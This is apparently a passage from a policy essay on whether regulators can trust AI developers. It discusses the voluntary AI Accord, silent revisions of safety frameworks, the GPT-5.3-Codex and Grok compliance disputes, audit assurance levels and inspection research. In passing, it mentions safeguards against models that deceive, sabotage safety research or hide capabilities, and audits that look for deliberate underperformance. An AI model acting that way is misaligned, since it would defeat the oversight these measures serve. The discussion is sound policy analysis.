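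The Accord has no legal force. According to National Law Review, it imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. When a reporter asked Trump whether the Accord was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*).

That description fits Hawley's account quite well, since the commitments she has in mind needn't be legal. The Accord's wording is less clear. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) points out that the Accord says companies "should" implement the four layers, and anyone can say what companies should do without promising to do it. But near the end, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a commitment on any ordinary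 reading.

It is harder to tell whom the companies made the pledge to. The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to assure customers. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives were agreeing to grade "each other's homework", which sounds like an arrangement among the companies, although none of the pledge's four layers has one company checking another. The text mentions building trust with "customers and the public", and the president signed it too.

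It matters who received the companies' promises, because the recipient of a promise can usually complain if it is broken and can also release the other side from it. If the companies made their promises only to each other, all six could agree to drop them. If they made them to the president, he could presumably release them. The text best supports the view that they made them to customers and the public, in which case no one is in a position to release them, but no one in particular has the job of complaining either.

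A regulator can still trust a company to keep a promise it made to someone else, as Hawley's example of the lift home from a party shows. But keeping this particular promise may not reveal much about the company. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. A company that hires an auditor it was going to hire anyway is like the friend who turns up at the pub for another reason. Officials would learn more from watching a company keep a promise that had become expensive.

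The September text also set no dates, so it would have been hard to tell when a company had broken its word. On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The wording on board review is softer: the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

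These dates are an improvement. On 1 January, anyone who can find out whether a company has hired an auditor will know whether it kept that commitment. The promise to "aim" for a board meeting is much harder to break, because a company could miss the date and still say that it tried. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

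### What changes when a framework changes

Developers have made far more detailed commitments in their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but they also revise these frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured what share of the changes a reader could learn about from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or an announcement.

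Zhu tried to collect every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, but could not retrieve three of them. Seven of the developers had at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven. A commitment was any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly. A change was *material* if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the developer, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

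Each material change then fell into one of three groups. Meta *announced* that a "high" risk finding would now mean "Deploy with mitigations" instead of "Do not release". Microsoft *partially announced* a change when it wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting" how often it would review its framework, but not that the minimum had gone from every six months to every twelve. OpenAI made a *silent* change when it replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and left this out of its twelve-item changelog.

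Under Zhu's strict standard, which counts a change as unidentified unless the developer fully announced it, 64% of material changes went unidentified. Under the lenient standard, which counts only silent changes, the figure was 30%. The table breaks these results down by the direction of the change, with percentages calculated from Zhu's counts.

| Type of change | Number | Announced | Partially announced | Silent |
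|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| Newly added | 151 | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 36% | 34% | 30% |

These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as unidentified would raise the strict figure to about 71% and the lenient one to about 43%.

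Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, or moved them to another document. Zhu coded changes that went in both directions as weakenings, but excluding them only lowers the figure to 70%. The 75% figure also excludes 173 new commitments, and if they are included, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. So the study shows that developers mostly loosened the promises they revised, but it doesn't show that their frameworks became weaker overall.

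Under the strict standard, weakenings went unidentified more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52%. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference well within what chance would produce. Developers were about as likely to mention a commitment they had loosened as one they had tightened, but their announcements of loosened commitments were more often partial and did not make clear what they had changed.

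That is also where the coding is least dependable. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the developers in the study. Zhu, the only human coder, wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. When two other Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu's final codes on whether a developer had announced a change was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, so the finding about weakenings needs checking by other people before anyone relies on it heavily.

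The broader finding that developers' accounts leave out a lot is better supported. The size of the figure depends on how finely one divides a framework into commitments, but even when Zhu counted whole sections, 49% went unidentified under the strict standard and 20% under the lenient one. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, so we can't tell whether these rates are unusual. The rates also don't show that anyone meant to hide anything, since people who write changelogs may just describe the changes they are proud of.

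### Promises that their maker can change

A commitment that its maker may change can still support trust. Suppose a neighbour agrees to drive you to work on weekdays but warns you that she may stop at any time. You trust her to drive you while the arrangement lasts and to tell you when it ends. She keeps her word if she tells you on Sunday that she is stopping, but she lets you down if she simply doesn't come on Monday.

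A developer that revises its framework without identifying the changes has only partly failed to give notice, because it normally publishes the new text, and anyone with both versions can compare them. Anthropic has made the comparison easy for five of its revisions by publishing redlines, copies with every edit marked. Zhu traced one of these revisions, and the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's prose accounts left two unidentified.

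A regulator with both texts therefore doesn't have to trust the developer's summary, but it should keep its own copies. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and the July 2026 version includes a changelog covering three earlier versions. Those versions were no longer on the site when Zhu collected the texts, so readers couldn't check the changes Anthropic described. Zhu proposes that the laws on frameworks, which already require developers to explain their revisions, should also require a list of every material change and its direction. This would take developers little effort, since they presumably know what they have changed.

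Notice that a commitment has been dropped doesn't help much if it is dropped just when it is needed. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety standards. It explained this openly and at length, but its account didn't mention 27 of the revision's 86 material changes. A promise to pause matters only once a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it. If the developer can withdraw the promise as that point approaches, people can trust it to tell them about the change, but they still need safeguards that don't depend on the promise.

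Anthropic has an argument on its side that a regulator should take seriously. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. A developer that must stop work whenever a test goes badly has a strong reason to find that the test went well, so a firmer commitment to act on the evidence may make the evidence less trustworthy.

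But this is a better reason to have someone else decide what follows from a bad result than to remove the consequence. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic while its competitors kept building. If so, a rule that bound every developer would remove some of the pressure.

Developers could also make their promises more dependable by weakening them only for models they haven't started to train. People could then count on the current commitments for the current model, and the developer could still correct a policy that turned out to be a mistake.

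### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A developer can also change what a commitment requires by reinterpreting it, without editing the text. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework, and thereby SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

OpenAI wrote in its safety report that the model was the first it was treating as "High capability" in cybersecurity, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". It did this without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report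 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI answered that The Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said that these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for long periods. It pointed out that it had tried to clarify this in the safety report. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the original wording wasn't ambiguous.

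OpenAI may well be right about what its drafters intended, but people usually hold someone to the expectations they created, whatever they privately meant. If a friend promises to buy dinner "if we win", and explains after Saturday's match that she meant the league, you might believe her and still think she owes you dinner. The timing also counts against OpenAI, which published its clarification along with the model, when the narrower reading had already become convenient. Zhu's method would not detect a change like this, because the framework's text stayed the same.

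Another problem with OpenAI's reading is that the company, according to Gallagher, says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but it doesn't seem to have been equally cautious about autonomy. It may have had other grounds for thinking that the model lacked this ability. Still, if a safeguard applies only when a developer finds an ability it can't measure well, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the developer has kept its commitment.

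xAI's framework shows that a clear number doesn't prevent such disputes. In August 2025, xAI committed itself not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%, and argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Zhu found that xAI replaced the numerical threshold with a more general criterion in June 2026, without publishing any account of the change.

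Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle these disputes before a model ships. A regulator could prevent some of them by asking each developer, well before a release, which results would trigger each safeguard and what it will do if it can't measure one of those results. The question about OpenAI's safeguards came up again in July 2026, when Fortune reported that some experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for models it uses internally on a large scale.

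## Whether checking a source replaces trust in it

When a developer and its critics disagree about what a safety framework requires, a regulator can check what the developer did by reading the test logs, rerunning a test or sending in an auditor. Some philosophers think this checking has a drawback, because people who check up on someone seem to have stopped trusting them.

Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy beforehand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a mother who trusts her son to drive straight home from work, but secretly follows him the whole way to make sure. She seems not to trust him after all, even if he drives straight home and never finds out.

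But she can take some precautions without losing trust. In J. Adam Carter's example, a parent buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car. The encyclopedia distinguishes this from following the car, which reduces the risk of betrayal, whereas insurance only reduces the damage if something goes wrong.

That explanation doesn't quite work. A host who locks away the silver before a party is limiting the damage a thief could do, but his guests would still be right to feel distrusted. And when two nurses check every dose of a dangerous drug, they reduce the risk of a mistake without either doubting the other, since anyone can misread a label. Whether a precaution shows distrust depends on why someone takes it. The mother follows the car because she doubts that her son will do as he said, while insurance makes sense even for parents of careful drivers.

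The claim that checking replaces trust is too broad, but it holds in some cases. If you won't accept what someone tells you until you have checked it, because you doubt that they will keep their commitment to be honest, you don't trust them on that point. Your reason for checking matters more than how much you check. A regulator can trust every developer and still rerun one randomly chosen test from each developer's report. But if it reruns a test because it suspects cheating, it doesn't trust that developer about that test.

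Baier's remark is also a prediction that inspection can destroy healthy trust. Whether it does depends partly on how the people being inspected react to it, which is an empirical question.

### O'Neill on audit

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that checks can't do away with trust. Auditors examine accounts, but someone has to judge whether the auditors are trustworthy. She thinks the old question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, and that "at some point we just have to trust".

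Her main complaint is about how Britain audited its public services. Officials chose performance indicators that were easy to measure, and people worked to improve the indicators. Schools had reason to pick whichever exam board set the easiest papers. Hospitals had reason to concentrate on whichever procedures shortened their waiting lists fastest, even if other patients had greater medical need.

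A fixed safety test could have the same effect. If a regulator approves any model that scores below 3 on some scale, developers have a reason to lower the score, which they could do without making the model less dangerous. Keeping the test questions secret should help, but perhaps not always. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models played some of the institutions. Secret tests narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test, rather than a forecast.

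O'Neill's alternative is "intelligent accountability", in which institutions would keep some freedom to run themselves but would account for their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence. She thinks well-placed trust comes from this kind of active inquiry, in which people can question a source and check its claims. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill added that audit should give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use. Medical consent forms may protect a hospital from lawsuits, but they often fail to give patients usable evidence because many patients can't understand them.

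She doesn't reject accountability, but she suspects that Britain has imposed the wrong kinds, partly because polls showed trust falling for decades while accountability grew. The polls are weak evidence for this, though her point about indicators doesn't depend on them. She accepts that malpractice could explain some of the fall, and in 2002 she had warned against relying on such polls because people who say they distrust an institution often keep using it.

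### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage, proposes auditors rather like O'Neill's expert judges. They would see confidential information and choose their own methods. Because audits can vary in depth, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers know how far to depend on an audit. The cost and readiness estimates in the table are rough and date from January 2026.

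| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes from the company | Deception it could miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks or months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000; feasible, with early pilots done |
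| AAL-2, months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, several years | Every model in full, and any system, process or decision it asks about | Little, provided that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties, or compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
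| AAL-4, continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections of buildings and chips | Almost nothing | Entirely new ways to cheat, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

If a developer reports that its model can't help build a biological weapon, an AAL-1 auditor could put its own questions to the model and might find a danger the developer had missed. But the auditor wouldn't know whether the developer had a more capable version running in-house. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests, look for signs that the model was performing below its ability, and confirm that the model it examined was the one on sale. If the developer had run five tests and reported only the best four, the auditor would have a fair chance of finding out.

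An AAL-3 auditor would watch major decisions as the developer made them. At AAL-4, auditors would assume that the developer may be trying to cheat. Several independent teams would inspect the developer, whistleblowers could earn rewards, and technicians would take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and his co-authors compare this with verifying an arms control treaty.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. Audits at the two lower levels are much better at finding carelessness than fraud, so an official who accepts an AAL-2 audit must still trust the company to be basically honest, or rely on something else, such as fines, to keep it honest. Officials should ask what the auditors hired under the White House Accord will be allowed to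 see.

Each level also adds someone or something to depend on. At AAL-1, a regulator depends on the company's word and on the auditor's skill and honesty. At AAL-2, it depends less on the company and more on the auditor's choice of what to sample. At AAL-3, it depends on the monitoring tools working and on whoever pays the auditors wanting the truth, since the proposal requires someone other than the company to pay them. At AAL-4, it depends on the chips, the cryptography, the inspectors and probably a government.

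O'Neill was right, then, that checking doesn't eliminate trust, but it can shift trust to people who are less likely to betray it. A developer may profit from hiding a bad result, while an independent inspector usually has much less to gain. If several teams inspect, all of them would have to fail before a lie got through, though extra auditors add little if they all read the same data. Checking can also replace some of the trust with reliance. A regulator can rely on an encryption method, which can't betray anyone, but must still trust the people who install and inspect it.

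### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A careful developer can benefit from an audit. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a company that openly describes its system's weaknesses gives useful material to competitors and people who might sue it, but gains only limited trust because nobody has verified what it says. An independent certificate would let it prove that it is better than a rival that merely sounds careful.

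AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a group of proposals for private organisations to do this work. The state would decide what safety outcomes it wants and license verifiers, which would compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball have each developed versions of the idea. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, that fixed rules soon go out of date, and that competition would push verifiers to keep their standards current. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five verifiers.

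The essay objects that developers would normally choose and pay their own verifiers. Competition might then have the opposite effect, because verifiers would compete for developers' business, and a developer can prefer a verifier that asks fewer questions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends private auditors but warns that similar arrangements in financial auditing led to "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis. Paying a fixed fee whatever the result doesn't solve the problem, since the auditor may still want next year's contract. Even a charity that charges nothing may soften its criticism if it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. The proposed safeguards include publishing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and setting up a body to inspect the audits. Other industries often consider an auditor's independence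 threatened if more than 10% or 15% of its income comes from one client. That limit would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few frontier developers.

The earlier example of the developer that hides 30% of its bad test results shows how much an auditor's independence matters. Without an auditor, a model that this developer calls safe has a 4.8% chance of being dangerous. Suppose an honest auditor finds 90% of the hidden results, and the regulator rejects those models. Only 3% of the bad results then stay hidden, and the chance of danger falls to about 2.5%. But if there is an even chance that the auditor will ignore what it finds to keep the contract, the chance of danger is about 3.7%, and roughly half of the benefit of the audit is lost.

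Even a perfect auditor of this kind can't bring the risk below 2.3%, because the tests leave that much risk even when everyone is honest. The public's limit in the example was about 0.5%, so an auditor needs the freedom to run a better test as well as the power to look for hidden results.

AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that judged a developer too generously would have to pay the claims. Carter's parent bought insurance to reduce the cost of a crash, but mandatory insurance would also bring in an insurer with a good reason to monitor the developer.

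An insurer loses money when it is wrong, which is an advantage over an auditor that loses nothing. But insurance works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. Insurers also have no record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a premium. For such risks, it may be better to charge developers a levy and let the regulator choose the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers levies, regulator-run funds and payment by insurers, but finds too little evidence to recommend any of them.

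### Inspectors and nursing homes

Parents sometimes trust a teenager in the hope of making him more trustworthy, and a regulator might hope for the same from a company. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) offers some evidence on whether this works, drawn from government inspections of 410 Australian nursing homes in 1987 and interviews with their directors. Inspectors were more distrustful and intervened more in homes that seemed untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care. Compliance improved more where directors felt that the inspectors had trusted them.

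The study doesn't establish that trust caused the improvement. Inspectors may have been good at spotting which directors were already putting things right, and those directors may have found the inspectors friendlier. The study looked at improvement and not only at which homes were good to begin with, which helps, but a director's plans to improve could still explain both the trust and the improvement.

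The homes whose directors felt trusted had also just been inspected, so the result is poor evidence that trust can replace checking. If anything, it suggests that the people who run a company can feel trusted while officials are checking it, which Baier's remark might lead one to doubt.

Another paper from the same research supports checking more directly. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai compared what 410 chief executives expected to happen if they broke the rules with how well their nursing homes complied. The executives' perceived chance of detection partly predicted compliance, but the perceived chance and severity of punishment did not. This suggests that a regulator shouldn't neglect inspections while raising fines. A €600 million fine might still influence an AI developer, since the inspectors in the study had only a narrow range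 of penalties.

Trust may also affect what inspectors find out. *Why openness with health inspectors pays* (1994) reports that lack of openness was typical of the bad homes, and that a free flow of information helped inspectors improve care. *Regulation and the Role of Trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) is a case study of 20 years of mine inspection in New South Wales. Inspectors there had preferred to advise and persuade, but after a mining disaster, political pressure pushed them into a much tougher approach. Although the old approach could let the industry capture its regulator, the new one could be just as counterproductive, because once trust was lost, mining companies withheld information and became worse at investigating their own accidents.

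How inspectors behave seems to matter as well as how often they come. American University reports research by Amirkhanyan and co-authors that links fair and competent government inspections to better care in nursing homes.

One policy that fits these findings is to start cooperatively and get tougher if a company abuses the trust. *A trust approach to regulating responsible businesses?* traces this idea to Ayres and Braithwaite, who proposed in 1992 that a regulator should keep cooperating as long as the company complies. The policy depends on the regulator noticing when a company stops complying. An inspector can walk around a nursing home and talk to the residents, but a model that could help build a weapon may show no sign of it in everyday use. An AI regulator that can only read summaries might cooperate with a dishonest developer for years. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models,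 so it is better placed than California to try this policy.

### Games with users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models trust and regulation as a mathematical game between three groups. Users choose whether to adopt an AI product, developers choose whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators choose whether to pay to enforce the rules. Players tend to copy others in their own group who are doing better. The table uses payoffs from one of the paper's examples and assumes that an unsafe product costs its user 2.

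| If the user adopts | User | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe product, rules enforced | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe product, rules not enforced | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe product, rules enforced | −2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe product, rules not enforced | −2 | 4 | 4 |

Regulators get more by not enforcing the rules, whatever developers do. Once regulators stop enforcing them, developers get 4 for making unsafe products and 3.5 for making safe ones, so they do better with unsafe products. Users then stop adopting the products, because they would lose 2 by adopting and get 0 by not adopting.

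Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps, but not steadily. Suppose that everyone adopts, and that each catch is worth 1.5 to the regulator after the cost of punishing the developer. Enforcement costs 0.5, so it is worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Developers do better by being safe only while more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. When developers are safe, regulators have nothing to catch and stop enforcing, and developers then become unsafe again. In some of the simulations, this cycle continued indefinitely.

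The best results came when users adopted a product only if the regulator had a good reputation. A regulator that skipped enforcement would then save 0.5 but lose an income of 4, so it does its job and developers make safe products. But if enforcement costs 5, it exceeds the regulator's income and the arrangement tends to break down. Users who follow this rule can also end up worse off where even an unsafe product would have been worth using, because they refuse it when the regulator has a bad reputation.

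*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) had language models play a game of this kind. The models tended to refuse to trust or cooperate, more so than standard theory predicts. Incentives for good regulation worked when users trusted fully, but making trust conditional could damage cooperation. Alalawi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that conditional trust helped when enforcement was cheap. The results also varied between language models. They may help predict how AI agents would behave in a regulatory system, but they are weak evidence about people or public agencies.

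In these games, to "trust" a product is to adopt it. In Alalawi and colleagues' basic model, if an unsafe product is still worth having, the model settles into a state where users "fully trust" even though every developer is cutting corners and no regulator is enforcing anything. Such a user needs only to judge that the product is worth the risk, not that anyone is honest or has kept a commitment. Someone else might trust a developer completely but not adopt its product because she has no use for it. So the games may correctly predict when people will adopt AI, but they don't show whether those people trust anyone, or whether checking would displace their trust.

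Two other models come closer, because they include the cost of checking. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users deal with developers repeatedly and can decide whether to keep checking based on how developers have behaved. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as checking less. A player monitors its partner until the partner has cooperated often enough, and then checks only occasionally. This strategy did well against players that always cooperated, always cheated, copied their partner's last move, or built up trust to exploit it.

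That is much more like the mother who stops following the car. But a player might check less only because a good record makes cheating seem unlikely, as Kant's neighbours relied on his habits, so the model doesn't separate trust from reliance on a record. The model is also a limited guide for regulators, because checking less saves money when the stakes are similar each time and a player can recover from being cheated. A developer might send nine honest reports about harmless models and first have a strong reason to lie in the tenth. A regulator that checks less as the record improves should therefore still check fully whenever a new model could do far more harm than the previous ones.

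## When the distinction breaks down

A regulator that checks a developer less often after nine accurate reports may have come to trust it, or may just expect the tenth report to be accurate. Its behaviour is the same either way, so one might doubt that the difference between reliance and trust matters. The distinction could be *lost*, so that there is no fact about which attitude someone has, or *hard to apply*, so that the attitudes differ but nobody can easily tell them apart. Philosophers and regulators face at least five situations where one or the other seems to happen.

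### Trust as a low estimate of risk

Some writers deny that trust adds anything to well-judged reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what Karen Jones calls "risk-assessment views", such as Diego Gambetta's. On these views, people trust someone when they rely on that person because they think the risk is low. The trusted person can have any motive, as long as it is likely to last.

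There is a good argument that the distinction breaks down when a regulator decides whether to approve a model. The regulator needs to know how likely the developer's report is to be right and how bad each kind of mistake would be. The developer's goodwill and commitment matter only because they make an accurate report more likely. If the regulator has already allowed for them in its estimate, giving the developer extra credit for being trustworthy would count them twice.

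But the view has odd results. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, imagines a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine and come back at seven every Monday for a month. The burglar relies on her to do the same next Monday and presumably thinks the risk is low, but it would be strange to say he trusts her to go out. Hatherley compares him with a patient whose doctor has managed his painful illness for 15 years and who is confident that she will help him again. The burglar and the patient might be equally confident, but only the patient could have grounds for complaint if things went wrong.

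Jones counts Russell Hardin among the risk-assessors, but Hardin's own words fit the label badly. In a passage that Hatherley quotes, Hardin says he wouldn't, in the usual sense, "trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve his interests, although he might rely on it heavily. He wanted the person he trusted to take his interests into account *because they were his*. Jones may still be right that a theory based on self-interest can't account for this, but Hardin was at least trying to distinguish trust from reliance.

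Suppose that two developers each have a 3% chance of wrongly reporting that a model is safe, one only by honest mistake and the other only by hiding a bad result. A regulator that accepts risks of up to 5% can approve both models without knowing which developer is which. It does need to know if it wants to reduce the risk, because a better test would help with the honest developer and an inspection with the dishonest one. A thorough risk assessor could take all of this into account, but no estimate of risk implies that a developer that hid a result has wronged anyone.

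The distinction remains, but on risk-assessment views "trust" names one attitude and the other has no name. It would be better to say that assessing risk is part of trusting *well*. Carter's account in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust* allows for this idea because it treats trusting as a performance with an aim, which people can presumably carry out with more or less skill.

### When the developer vouches for itself

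A regulator may say that it doesn't trust a developer at all and only relies on evidence that the developer is competent and has good reason to be honest. But suppose that the developer supplied this evidence too. It sent the engineers' qualifications, the incident record and the description of its internal reviews. The regulator then faces a regress:

1. It accepts the safety report because it has evidence that the developer reports accurately.
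2. That evidence came from the developer, so it needs a reason to accept the evidence.
3. If that reason also came from the developer, it needs another one, and so on.

The regulator's chain of reasons for relying on a developer must go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop at something the regulator accepts without a further reason. No agency can complete an endless chain, and a circular one would let any dishonest developer vouch for itself. If the chain stops at the developer's word, the regulator seems to have been trusting the developer all along.

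That last step doesn't follow. The man under the cliff climbed a flimsy rope because he had no better option, and a regulator might similarly act as if a developer's account of itself is accurate without believing it, which would be gambling rather than trusting. The regress shows that the regulator has no independent support for relying on the developer. That is a problem, but it doesn't establish whether the regulator trusts the developer or merely relies on it.

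Some simple arithmetic shows how much a developer's evidence about itself is worth. Suppose the regulator is 80% confident that a developer is honest, and the developer sends in a spotless record. If a dishonest developer would be just as likely to send one, the regulator should remain 80% confident, however long the record is. Now suppose the record comes from customers whom the developer doesn't control, and that 95% of honest developers but only 40% of dishonest ones would have a clean one. The regulator's confidence should then rise to

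(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.90.

Evidence from the developer can be even stronger if a dishonest developer would be unlikely to provide it. If half of honest developers but only a tenth of dishonest ones would voluntarily disclose an embarrassing failure, doing so should raise the regulator's confidence that the developer is honest from 80% to about 95%.

The best way to stop the regress is therefore to find evidence that the developer didn't select, for example from former employees or from researchers who have tested the released model. These people are also sources, so the regulator needs some reason to believe them. But they have different interests, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

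Philosophers have proposed other stopping points. Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that when a norm in force requires someone to do something, we are entitled by default to trust them to do it. We need no positive evidence, as long as nothing counts against trusting them. California and New York ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so on this view a regulator could start by trusting developers to obey. However, a developer's large financial stake in the answer may cancel the entitlement.

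On Kappel's reliabilist account, whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process behind it is reliable. An official who trusts only honest developers could then be justified without being able to prove that they are honest. This stops the regress in theory, but it is little help to an official who has to defend a decision in court. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) holds that trust has a foundational role in testimony. If so, perhaps nobody can justify all of their trust in other people's words at once. People who trust most of what they hear could still doubt a particular company.

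These three proposals stop the regress by permitting trust without independent evidence, but they don't turn that trust into reliance on evidence, so the distinction still holds. A regulator whose information all comes from the developer can only trust the developer, gamble on it, or look for another source. A regulator can check whether it is in this position by listing its reasons for believing the developer and who supplied each one.

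### Relying because there is no choice

Suppose three officials have to rely on one developer's report to make a decision. One trusts the developer, one distrusts it and one has no opinion. Asking about their attitudes may seem pointless, since they have to use the report anyway.

A regulator with only one source of safety evidence may be able to avoid relying on it by refusing approval. But refusal isn't always possible. The law might grant approval automatically unless the regulator finds evidence against the model, or the model might already be in use by the time the regulator hears about it.

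People who have no choice but to rely on something can still rely on it in different ways. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, quotes a trail-running manual that warns runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles they haven't tested. When a runner has nowhere else to step, the manual advises slowing down and, if possible, finding something to hold on to. A runner who doesn't trust the bridge still puts their full weight on it, but crosses more carefully than one who does.

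Nguyen also describes being in a head-on car crash. Afterwards, he relied on other drivers as much as before, and he would have given the same estimate of their goodwill if asked. But he could no longer take it for granted that they would stay on their side of the road.

The three officials may likewise sign the same approval and then behave differently. The distrustful official might approve the model for three months instead of a year, or warn hospitals about the danger that the developer says is absent. These precautions don't prove distrust, because the stakes alone can justify them, but the officials' recorded reasons should differ. If a second source becomes available, the official who distrusts the developer will probably be eager to use it, while the one who trusts the developer may not see the need.

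Forced reliance makes the distinction hard to apply from the outside, but the distinction still holds. The greater danger may be that people who have to rely on a source start to think they trust it. Hatherley writes that a patient's vulnerability forces them to trust a doctor. Strictly speaking, illness forces the patient only to accept treatment, and they can take the pills and still look up the side effects because they don't fully trust the doctor.

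### When a promise is also the law

Suppose a developer promises to report every bad test result, and the legislature then makes this a legal duty backed by fines. A developer that reports out of conscience will now send the same reports as one that fears the fines, so a regulator can't tell from the reports which kind of developer sent them, however many accurate ones it receives.

In a real company, both motives are probably present, and each might be enough by itself to keep the company honest. The regulator can trust the company and also rely on the fines, so there can be a fact about the regulator's attitude even if there is no fact about which motive explains the company's honesty. Similarly, people who lend money to a friend under a written contract may trust the friend and also be glad of the contract.

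A source that acts from fear of a penalty poses no problem for Hawley's account, which ignores motives. But if Baier is right that fear is the wrong motive, the regulator may not find out whether its trust was well placed until the penalty lapses.

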